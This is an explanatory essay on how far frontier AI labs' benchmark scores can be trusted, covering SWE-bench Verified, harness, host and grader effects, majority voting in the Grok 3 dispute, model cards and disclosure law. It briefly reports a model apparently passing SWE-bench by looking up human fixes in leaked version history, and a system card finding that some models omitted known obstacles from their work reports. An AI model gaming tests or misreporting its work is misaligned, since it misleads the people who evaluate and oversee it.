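# Can frontier AI labs' benchmark claims be trusted? Model cards, independent evaluation and reproducible methods

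## What does a benchmark score claim, and what would checking it take?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do and to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, divides a benchmark into three parts: a test dataset, separate from the data on which the model trained; a task, which the dataset represents; and a metric, which usually turns the model's successes and failures into a single number.

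Benchmark scores have influenced the direction of AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on a US defence agency's 1987 speech-recognition test, and that this result helped cause a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, did much to end the slump.

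Most people now see benchmark scores in the tables that companies publish when they release a model. The company tests its own model, often copies its rivals' figures from their announcements, and chooses which benchmarks to include. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the model evaluations researcher Lawrence Chan noted that OpenAI's table for GPT-4o had only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's table for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. News outlets then repeat the companies' figures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Next Web (2026) relayed a rise from 83.0% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line.

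Buyers use these tables to pick a model, and investors who want to know which developer is ahead have few other figures that are so easy to compare. Regulators rely on benchmarks too. Eriksson and colleagues point out that, under the EU AI Act, benchmarks bear on whether a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk. Forecasters use scores to plot trends. The research organisation Epoch AI fits a single capability index to scores from 59 benchmarks, and its page *Included benchmarks* counts 264 models with an index score. The laboratories also use benchmarks to judge how dangerous their own models are. There the concern is that a score is too low, rather than too high as in a sales table, so evaluators put work into elicitation, which means prompting and equipping a model until the test shows its full ability.

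### One claim, taken apart

Benchmark claims often take the form "model X scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified". For example, the trade outlet TechInformed reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on that benchmark, but did not give the test conditions.

SWE-bench consists of real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code, and has to edit the code. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen, those that failed before the human programmers' fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after. The task counts as solved only if both groups pass. The original collection has 2,294 tasks, many of them defective. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them, with three developers reviewing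 each task. A serious objection from any one of the three removed the task. This screening eliminated 68.3% of the sample, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified. "Verified" therefore means that people checked the tasks, not that anyone checked a model's score.

Eighty per cent ought to mean, then, that the model resolved 400 issues out of 500. Seven things are still open.

Checking a benchmark score requires knowing which version of the model was tested. A developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, before releasing one under a product name, and often updates the product afterwards. OpenAI tied its GPT-4o result to a dated version, gpt-4o-2024-05-13. Comparisons can mislead when the version isn't specified. Chan found that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had by then released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo.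 Claude 3 Opus scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both.

A score also depends on which version of the benchmark was run. The SWE-bench site lists several collections under the same name, including a cheaper "Lite" set of 300 tasks and a "Multimodal" set of 480 whose issues include images. *SWE-bench*, a web summary of Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model 93.9% on Verified and 59.0% on Multimodal. The number of tasks varies even within Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports a score of 74.9% on a fixed subset of 477 tasks that the company had validated on its own infrastructure. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 71.5%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to about 76.1%, if it solved them all. The true effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks when it runs the test,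 and its *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that the omission would move one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model during the test, including its prompts, tools, memory and handling of context. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* described a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Other harnesses do far more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 on this benchmark. Testers also choose the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model computes before it answers. Anthropic's Claude 4 table shows, for each benchmark, the highest score the model reached with or without its "extended thinking" mode.

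A benchmark score depends on how many attempts the model gets, which is easy to overlook. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Anthropic published two figures for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified, 72.7% and 80.2%. For the higher figure, it sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. That figure is neither pass@1 nor pass@k, because the system makes several attempts but submits only one answer. A customer who sends one request gets the model without this sampling and selection, which is the setup that scored 72.7%.

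What a pass means also depends on how the answers are graded. SWE-bench uses a suite of tests, while some other benchmarks use a second language model, and the choice of model can change the score. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, paid four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches that had passed the tests. Its *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have merged many of these pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The sample covered 95 of the 500 issues.

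The last open point is who ran the test. A first-party score comes from the model's developer, and a third-party score comes from anyone else. A verified score is one that the benchmark's maintainer obtained by its own procedure, usually on a hidden test set, which it withholds from the public so that no model can have trained on the tasks. Some hidden sets still carry some risk of a leak. ARC Prize, a foundation that sets abstract puzzles for AI systems, sends its "semi-private" set to developers' servers when it tests their models. SWE-bench Verified has no hidden set. The model does not see the grading tests during the run, but the issues and the human fixes are on public websites, and OpenAI warned at the launch that models trained on internet text had probably seen them. The presence of test tasks or their answers in training data is called contamination.

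### Three safeguards

Documentation, reproducible methods and independent evaluation all make a score more credible, but they guard against different failures.

Documentation lets readers know what the tester did. It usually takes the form of a model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages that lists the model's version, intended uses, metrics and evaluation data, and breaks down results by groups such as age or skin type. Several laboratories now publish a much longer version, called a system card. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has separate sections on SWE-bench and on decontamination, the removal of test material from the training data.

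Even a full description can contain a mistake or omit a detail that mattered. Reproducible methods address this by letting others rerun the test and check whether they get the same score, with some allowance for chance. If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks on average, and its results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a single run's score is at most √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A rerun at 78.5% would therefore be no evidence against a claim of 80%. Smaller tests need a wider allowance. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, and got averages between 74% and 80% under different prompts and settings. The variation was in the same range when the set-up stayed fixed.

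In an independent evaluation, someone with no stake in the score runs the test. A developer testing its own model picks the harness, decides when to stop trying and chooses which result to publish. It gains from a high score at each step, so its choices can favor one even if it acts in good faith.

A model card, an independent evaluation and a reproducible method can each exist without the other two. Anthropic documented the method behind Sonnet 4's 80.2%, but nobody outside the company produced the figure, and nobody outside can repeat it without the internal scoring model. OpenAI's public code library simple-evals contains the exact wording and default settings it uses to run GPQA Diamond, so anyone with access to the model can repeat the run. But the code is not a model card, and a score that OpenAI obtains with it is still a first-party score. ARC Prize can test a model that has no card,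 using tasks that outsiders cannot see and so cannot rerun.

An evaluation can be both independent and openly documented. Epoch AI has no model of its own to sell in these comparisons, and for SWE-bench Verified it publishes its tools, token limits, reasons for excluding tasks and a dated log of changes. But independent evaluations can still go wrong. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss through an intermediary service, one hosting company did not receive the reasoning-effort setting correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An outside score below the developer's may mean that the developer exaggerated or that the outside evaluator's connection was faulty.

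### Four questions for any score

When a lab launches a model with a table of benchmark scores, a reader can ask whether the tester obtained each score as described, whether it came from the model on sale, whether the other models in the table were tested under comparable conditions, and whether the test was sound.

Rerunning a benchmark can check whether the tester obtained the score as described, and the laboratories seem to do fairly well on this check. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA figures with those from its own runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models in the comparison. Chan, though sceptical of press releases, thought that outright fraud was rare and that the specific claims were almost always correct.

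A benchmark score may not apply to the model on sale, because a product is more than a set of trained weights. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same weights, but R&D World (2026) lists their Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores as 88.0 and 84.3, respectively. When a safety filter fires, Fable 5 hands the task over to an older model partway through. The lower figure is the relevant one for Fable customers. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and notes that it ran the test without production safeguards. Testing this way is sensible for measuring danger, but the score doesn't show what a subscriber can get the product to do.

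Launch tables are weakest at comparing models under the same conditions, because the columns so often come from different testers. In its Claude 4 post, Anthropic gave its own models' scores on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's on 477, and disclosed the difference in a footnote. Chan describes a case where the difference in method mattered more to the ranking. OpenAI announced a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using a prompt that had the model reason step by step, while the rivals' figures came from tests without that prompt. Under the rivals' method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

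None of the three safeguards ensures that the test itself is sound, because all of them concern how people run a test and report on it. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to build. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, even though three developers had approved each task. Reruns would not have exposed the fault, since a faulty test rejects the same correct patch every time.

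## How far can a score move while the model stays the same?

A faulty test produces the same result on every run, but nearly everything else about a benchmark run can vary between testers and change the score. Epoch AI examined these factors, from the wording of the prompt to the hardware the model runs on, and found that the harness and the choice of company hosting the model had the largest effects. Some of the other effects are too small to distinguish from chance.

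### Prompt, temperature and chance

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks. The tester sends the model 198 science questions, each with four possible answers, and reads off a letter for each, so the only choices are the wording around the question and the sampling settings. The main setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run the test and found that each runs it differently. EleutherAI's library sets the temperature to 0, so the model always picks the likeliest word. OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench both use 0.5, but only simple-evals tells the model to think step by step. The code that OpenAI released with its open model gpt-oss uses 1.0 and yet another prompt, so OpenAI itself has published two different setups for the test.

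Evaluators choose even the order of the answer options in a multiple-choice test. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations that combine different prompts, scoring methods and orders of the four options. A model that knew the material and ignored the layout would score the same under every order, because a correct answer counts wherever it appears in the list.

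Differences of this kind are easy to overinterpret. Scores in Epoch AI's gpt-oss runs ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI cautioned that the differences were not statistically significant on so short a test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* left out this caveat and presented the spread as an effect of the configuration.

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 85% on 198 questions, this is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so a model that scores 85% could have an accuracy anywhere from 80% to 90% on the whole pool. At 77%, the middle of the gpt-oss range, the standard error is 3.0 points, and chance could easily produce a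 six-point gap between the best and worst of several settings.

That formula combines random variation between runs with variation from the choice of questions, and repeating the test reduces only the first. A model that always gets 150 of the 198 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 38 would average 85%. Its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the average of ten runs would vary by only 0.5. But the 198 questions may be easier or harder for this model than graduate-level science in general, and that uncertainty stays at about 2.0 points however many times the tester repeats the test.

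Scores can still vary between runs when the temperature is set to zero. *Dating the Model* (2026) cites several studies in which models gave unstable results at that setting, and others that trace variation to the hardware, the numerical precision and the number of requests a server processes together. It adds another cause, the current date, which some systems insert into the model's instructions without telling the tester, so the prompt changes daily. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, don't let users of their public interfaces set a seed, a number that makes a program draw the same "random" values each time, and that a seed wouldn't guarantee identical answers anyway. Testers therefore have to run the test several times and report the spread of scores.

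Chance matters most when scores are close together. On 1 September 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI listed SWE-bench Verified results for models it had run in the same harness. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, and GLM 5.3 was sixth with 95.4%, a gap of 1.6 points, or eight of the 500 tasks. If the two results were independent, a gap of up to about 2.4 points would be compatible with equal ability. But both models attempted the same tasks, so the significance of the gap depends on how much their failures overlap. Opus 5 failed 15 tasks and GLM 5.3 failed 23. If GLM 5.3 failed the same 15 and eight more, two equally good models would produce a result this lopsided less than one time in a hundred. If the two models failed entirely different tasks, equally good models would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

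### The harness

On tests where the model works as an agent, running commands and editing files over many steps, the tester chooses much more than a prompt. For example, the harness can limit how much of a file the model sees at once. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about two points, so chance can't explain differences of that size.

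Earlier models also showed gaps between harnesses, one of them much larger. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. GPT-4o scored 23% in the SWE-agent harness and 33.2% in Agentless. DeepSeek claimed 57.6% for R1-0528 using Agentless, while Epoch AI's own run gave 33%. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch AI's harness, and runs that broke down this way counted as failures. They don't say whether R1 was one of these models, but if it was, that would account for a large shortfall without DeepSeek having invented its score.

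An evaluator's own scores can also stop being comparable with one another. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and limits on how much text a model may process, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models, and its default chart now shows only results from the new version.

Nobody has found a harness that suits every purpose. A plain, standard one is usually enough for comparing models. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* does this, using the same set-up for every model on a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. But a standard harness may understate what a model can do in the product its developer trained it for. Epoch AI thinks that measuring the frontier of ability requires products such as Claude Code, but warns that tailoring a harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test. A lab can therefore defend using its own harness,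 but printing the result beside a rival's score from a plainer one makes the comparison unfair.

### Several attempts, and the Grok 3 chart

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5, four attempts give 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The gain over a whole benchmark is usually smaller because tasks differ. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@4. Pass@k also relies on the benchmark's grader to identify a successful attempt, whereas a programmer with a new bug has to work out which of the four patches works.

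Majority voting avoids that problem. The tester samples several answers to each question and submits the most common one. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time has a 68% chance of being right with five votes and about a 95% chance with 64, if a coin toss decides ties. Voting lowers accuracy on such questions when the model is usually wrong, so a model that is right 40% of the time falls to 32% with five votes. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with well under half of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered.

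Averaging pass@1 over several runs also takes several attempts, but it makes the score steadier without raising it on average. Publishing the best of several runs raises the score. For the imaginary model with 38 uncertain questions, the best of four runs would be about 1.6 points above the true average.

In February 2025 a public quarrel broke out over a chart that mixed voting with single attempts. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gave the company's new model 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The score came from "cons@64", a majority vote over 64 answers. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* sets out the figures behind the dispute, in per cent:

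| Model | Single attempts | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6 | missing from xAI's chart |

xAI's models had the two highest scores when only they used voting, but OpenAI's model came first when all the models were scored on single attempts. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) quotes the exchange that followed on X. Boris Power of OpenAI wrote of the incentives for the Grok team "to cheat and deceive in evals", and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied, "We just used the same method you guys used".

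Power's charge seems too strong. xAI named the voting method in the same sentence as the 93.3%, and it also published the single-attempt scores. His further claim, that o3-mini was better in every evaluation, goes far beyond one mathematics exam. Babuschkin's defence is weak too. OpenAI had mixed the two methods in a chart, but Data Phoenix points out that it gave the advantage of voting to its older model, o1, and showed the newer o3-mini ahead on single attempts. xAI's mixture favoured the model it was promoting, Grok, and OpenAI's did not. Even a fair chart would not have settled which model was better at mathematics, because a year's AIME has only 30 questions. The standard error at 85% is therefore 6.5 points, and the gap between 77.3% and 86.6% is about three questions.

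### How the labs ran SWE-bench Verified

The labs' published scores for SWE-bench Verified differ in several of these respects. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks, and for o3-mini it averaged pass@1 over four trials. Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3, apparently on the full set. Anthropic changed its method several times. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks with a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It averaged five trials for Opus 4.5, 25 trials with reasoning turned on for Opus 4.6, and five trials at maximum reasoning effort for Opus 4.7.

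Some of these differences hardly matter. An average of 25 trials is steadier than an average of four, but neither method tends to produce a higher score. The missing tasks probably make little difference either. Testers usually omit a task because it doesn't run properly on their machines, for example when a test needs network access. Epoch AI calculates that its 16 omissions could change a score by 3.2 points at most, if a model solved everything else and none of the 16. That is unlikely, since models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one run elsewhere.

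Tools and reasoning matter more because they can change what the model is able to do. When Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, part of any difference in scores could have come from turning reasoning on, and readers can't tell how much. Published scores are therefore hard to compare even when they are all accurate, whether they are for one company's successive models or for rival companies' models.

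The test environment can affect a score more than all of this if it contains the answers. The Decoder describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer found that the test environment apparently held each project's complete version history, including changes made after the bug report, and that the model had looked up the human fixes. Epoch AI deletes the later history before each run and blocks network access.

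### The company that hosts the model

A tester who doesn't run a model on their own machines has to reach it through a company's programming interface (API), and the choice of API alone can affect the score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI found that its models score up to 3% higher on SWE-bench Verified through its newer API than through its older one, which most of the industry imitates. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own API and the standard one on tau-bench, which tests how an agent deals with a simulated user.

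Anyone can host an open model, and its score can also vary with the host. Epoch AI ran the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through about 15 hosting routes, changing nothing else, and averaged four runs for each. By The Decoder's reading of the resulting chart, the model scored around 80% on Together and Fireworks and below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud.

A gap of 40 points is weak evidence about GLM-4.6 itself, because many of the failures came from the hosts. Some returned empty or truncated answers, and some refused requests because they had received too many. Others cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times, then marked the question wrong. It chose that rule to measure the hosts and doesn't use it for its benchmarking hub, where it normally resolves all errors before publishing scores. Its result therefore shows what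 could happen to a careless tester, and the typical error in published scores should be much smaller.

Epoch AI found that hosting providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and it notes that providers tend to fix such faults over time. The first weeks after a launch, when people most want an independent score, are therefore when a low score is most likely to be the provider's fault. Evaluators can use the developer's own service as a reference, but they may not want to send it private test questions.

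### The grader

On GPQA Diamond, a short piece of code finds the letter in the model's answer, and a tester can adjust that code to catch unusual phrasings. *There Is No Neutral Harness* excludes a prompt that asks the model to restate the answer in words, because matching free text to one of the options would need a similarity rule. Errors in that rule would look the same as errors by the model.

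A language model used as a judge has its own settings, such as its temperature and the format of its prompt. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) examines such judges on tasks where an agent has to call software tools. Changing the temperature of one judge, Qwen3-32B, moved its agreement score by at most 0.6 points over 3,771 records. Changing the format of the judge's prompt moved the score by more than five points for one pairing of judge and model. The size of this effect was different for another pairing, and on hard questions the effect could even reverse direction. Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction for the judge's prompt, and a report that names the judge but not its prompt omits a detail that can affect the score more than temperature does.

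### Noise and choice

The difference between noise and choice has an exact form. Let S be the score and C the configuration, meaning everything the tester sets up. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026), a proposal for spreading evaluations over many independent computers, uses the law of total variance to split the variation in S:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | C)] + Var(E[S | C])

The first term is the scatter between runs with the same configuration. The second is the variation in the average score between configurations. Adding runs with the same configuration shrinks the first term but not the second.

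Longer tests don't reduce the variation between harnesses. Suppose that reasonable harnesses produce average scores with a standard deviation of four points, and that a model scores about 80% on 500 tasks. Chance adds a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points, which brings the total to 4.4 because the variances add. With 5,000 tasks the total would still be 4.0, but a lab that reported only the error from chance would claim a precision of about half a point. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulations with prompts, judges and temperatures. The usual confidence intervals miss the true value more often as the number of test items grows, because they narrow around a figure that still depends on the set-up.

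Random variation between runs, the selection of questions and small hardware effects all add noise to a score. Testers can't remove this noise, and they can't easily exploit it without running the test repeatedly and keeping the best result. They need only report the number of runs and the standard error. Host failures are faults, not noise or a legitimate choice, and testers should fix them before publishing.

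A lab chooses the prompt, temperature, harness, reasoning effort, subset of tasks, number of attempts, method of combining them, and grader. It should disclose all of these choices, including those that turned out not to matter, and say how many configurations it tried. *Hidden Measurement Error* cites a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues, who examined research that uses language models to label data. They found that someone who picked the model and prompt with bad intent could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant results. Benchmarks are a different use of language models, but a lab that tries ten harnesses and reports the best one has the same kind of freedom.

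Epoch AI shows that an evaluator can disclose its methods briefly. It states that it uses each model's default temperature and leaves the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a question) empty, and it publishes the definitions of several of its tests. These choices can favor some models over others, since a default that suits one may not suit another. But a critic who objects to a choice can change it and run the test again.

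## What is lost when a model comes without a model card?

Several major models have reached the public before their model cards did, and at least one never got its own card. Critics objected mainly because the cards would have described safety tests, but there is also a case for trusting a benchmark score less when it is published without a card. The argument assumes that without a card, readers don't know how the developer ran its tests or exactly which model it tested, don't see the results that came out badly, and have no fixed document to hold the developer to later.

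Each premise assumes both that cards contain the information and that nothing else does.

### What a card adds

The premise about test conditions is the weakest, because companies often publish the conditions somewhere else. In its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind names the kinds of benchmark it used and refers readers to a separate web page for the methods. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, but it explained in a footnote to the launch post that the model's claimed score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified would fall to 52.1% if the 23 tasks OpenAI leaves out counted as failures.

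It is harder to tell from a launch post which model was tested, since one product name can cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* distinguishes a fast model, gpt-5-main, from a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Both have smaller versions, and a router decides which model answers each question. ChatGPT also has a setting that runs gpt-5-thinking with extra parallel computation. A reader told only that "GPT-5" got a certain score can't tell which of these produced it. The card labels each one and explains that its evaluations focus on the two main models. But OpenAI keeps training the router on users' behaviour, so even someone who has read the card can't know exactly what a customer will be using a few months later.

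A lab can settle much of this in one line by giving a dated model identifier, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Google's launch post for Gemini 4 Carbon, a flagship model announced in October 2026, had no identifier, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026).

Model cards matter most for bad results, which a company has little reason to advertise. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several such results from OpenAI's card for two models it released in late 2026. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their rules, and adjusted them in response. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is mostly about record scores and lower costs.

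Launch tables sometimes include unfavourable results. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, counted 17 rows in Google's table for Carbon, and in two of them a rival's model came first. But a table doesn't show which tests the company left out. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports Google's finding that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as its predecessor, Argon, in internal tests. Yet Franzen reports that in independent testing Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge. Both findings may be correct, because the tests were different, but only the favourable one came from Google.

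A company can also be selective in its own documentation. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always won. A model card makes bad results more likely to become public, but doesn't guarantee it.

A model card is only partly a fixed record, because companies edit their cards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026, and the card's change log lists revisions made on 9 September. In one of them, OpenAI expanded its warning that a model which passes the alignment tests may still be unreliable in other settings. Readers can see from the log that the text changed and roughly how.

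Google's record of changes to its cards is less detailed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says the company may update cards from time to time, but its public index, *Model cards*, gives only one "published or updated" date for each. The index dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card to 27 June 2025, although Google had published a card for the preview version on 16 April. A footnote in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* card says the company changed the model's name throughout when the model became generally available. Readers would need a copy of the older text to check whether anything else had changed.

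Outsiders can keep such copies. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks company documents, stores each version with a digital fingerprint that changes if the text does. It logged a revision to a Gemini card on 7 August 2026, but Google had only updated a list of its other cards. The same method would work on a launch post, so a card is a better record only if the company keeps a change log or the card's fixed format makes changes easier to spot.

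### Three launches in 2025

The companies had promised to publish documentation before any law required it. In July 2023 seven of them, including Google and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to publish reports on all significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group, including xAI, promised to be open about how they assessed severe risks.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it with a table of benchmark scores, but didn't publish a model card until 22 days later. In the meantime, it told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published the card somewhat sooner than that. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report only after the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

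In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments with this release. Google replied that it was keeping them. The dispute was about safety testing, not how Google had obtained its coding scores.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card appeared. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model", meaning not one of the most capable. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a card. OpenAI also published some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new web page.

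xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and presented it as the most intelligent model in the world. The card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. xAI doesn't seem to have explained the delay. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, wrote on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but at that point nobody outside could see the results. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the release for its lack of a system card. The card that finally appeared dealt with misuse, deception and dangerous capabilities, so it did little to explain the benchmark scores from the launch.

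Google's and OpenAI's explanations make some sense if a model card is only a safety document. An experimental model may still be changing, and a model weaker than one already on sale may add little danger. But neither explanation justifies leaving out benchmark details, because both companies used scores to persuade people to try these models. A customer choosing between two cheap models needs to know the test conditions as much as someone choosing between two flagships.

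### Launches in late 2026

By late 2026 the largest companies usually published a model card by the time the public could use the model. The wait for a card now came between the model's announcement and general access.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, gave it first to approved cybersecurity partners, and opened it more widely on 13 October. Google's index also dates Argon's model card 13 October. The card is 14 pages long, according to Mowshowitz, and includes benchmark results. A separate safety and security report is 217 pages long.

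Carbon followed on 28 October, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, introduced it in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Google published the 17 rows of scores that day, but no technical report. At first, only a small group of cyber defenders had access. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November. A version of Google's card index whose newest entry is from 5 November lists Argon but not Carbon, so the scores seem to have circulated for at least a week without a card. The index doesn't show whether one arrived with the general release.

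During those 13 days, most people could neither read a card describing the tests nor try the model, but the scores still spread. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model* reported that Carbon beat its OpenAI and Anthropic rivals in almost every test, "according to figures provided by Google". Mowshowitz complained in his weekly newsletter that Google had announced a model nobody could use, and that Carbon had largely invalidated his reading of Argon's cards after only two weeks.

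Google's reason was safety. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company would roll Carbon out "gradually + responsibly", with trusted cyber defenders first, which is sensible for a model that is good at finding security flaws. Google also disclosed one important test condition in the announcement by saying that it had run the cybersecurity evaluations without guardrails. The public had one outside check from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which had already tested Carbon and put it first on its Intelligence Index with 59 points, one ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. That result supports Google's general claim that Carbon was a leading model, but it doesn't confirm the individual rows of Google's table.

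OpenAI had a card ready when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, Sol. Mowshowitz noticed that the company edited the card that same day, softening a statement about AI self-improvement from something that was coming to something that might happen someday. The card contains plenty of test results, but many of them answer a different question from the launch post. To judge whether Astra could speed up AI research to a risky degree, OpenAI used five tests. They asked the model to:

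- find out why OpenAI's own experiments had failed
- write faster programs for an OpenAI chip
- shorten the training of a small language model
- improve a trained model within a fixed budget
- build models for machine-learning competitions

None of these is among the headline benchmarks in the launch post. OpenAI claims there that the model leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and gains 9 points over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. It also reports a gain of 6.2 points on GDPval v2, an internal benchmark. Nobody outside OpenAI can run GDPval v2 without the company's help, so readers depend entirely on what it chooses to publish about that result. Even a model card published on time is of little use for checking a launch claim unless it covers the benchmark in question.

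### What the law requires at release

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires "frontier developers" to publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law defines frontier developers as companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Companies can include this information in a model card or system card. Large developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

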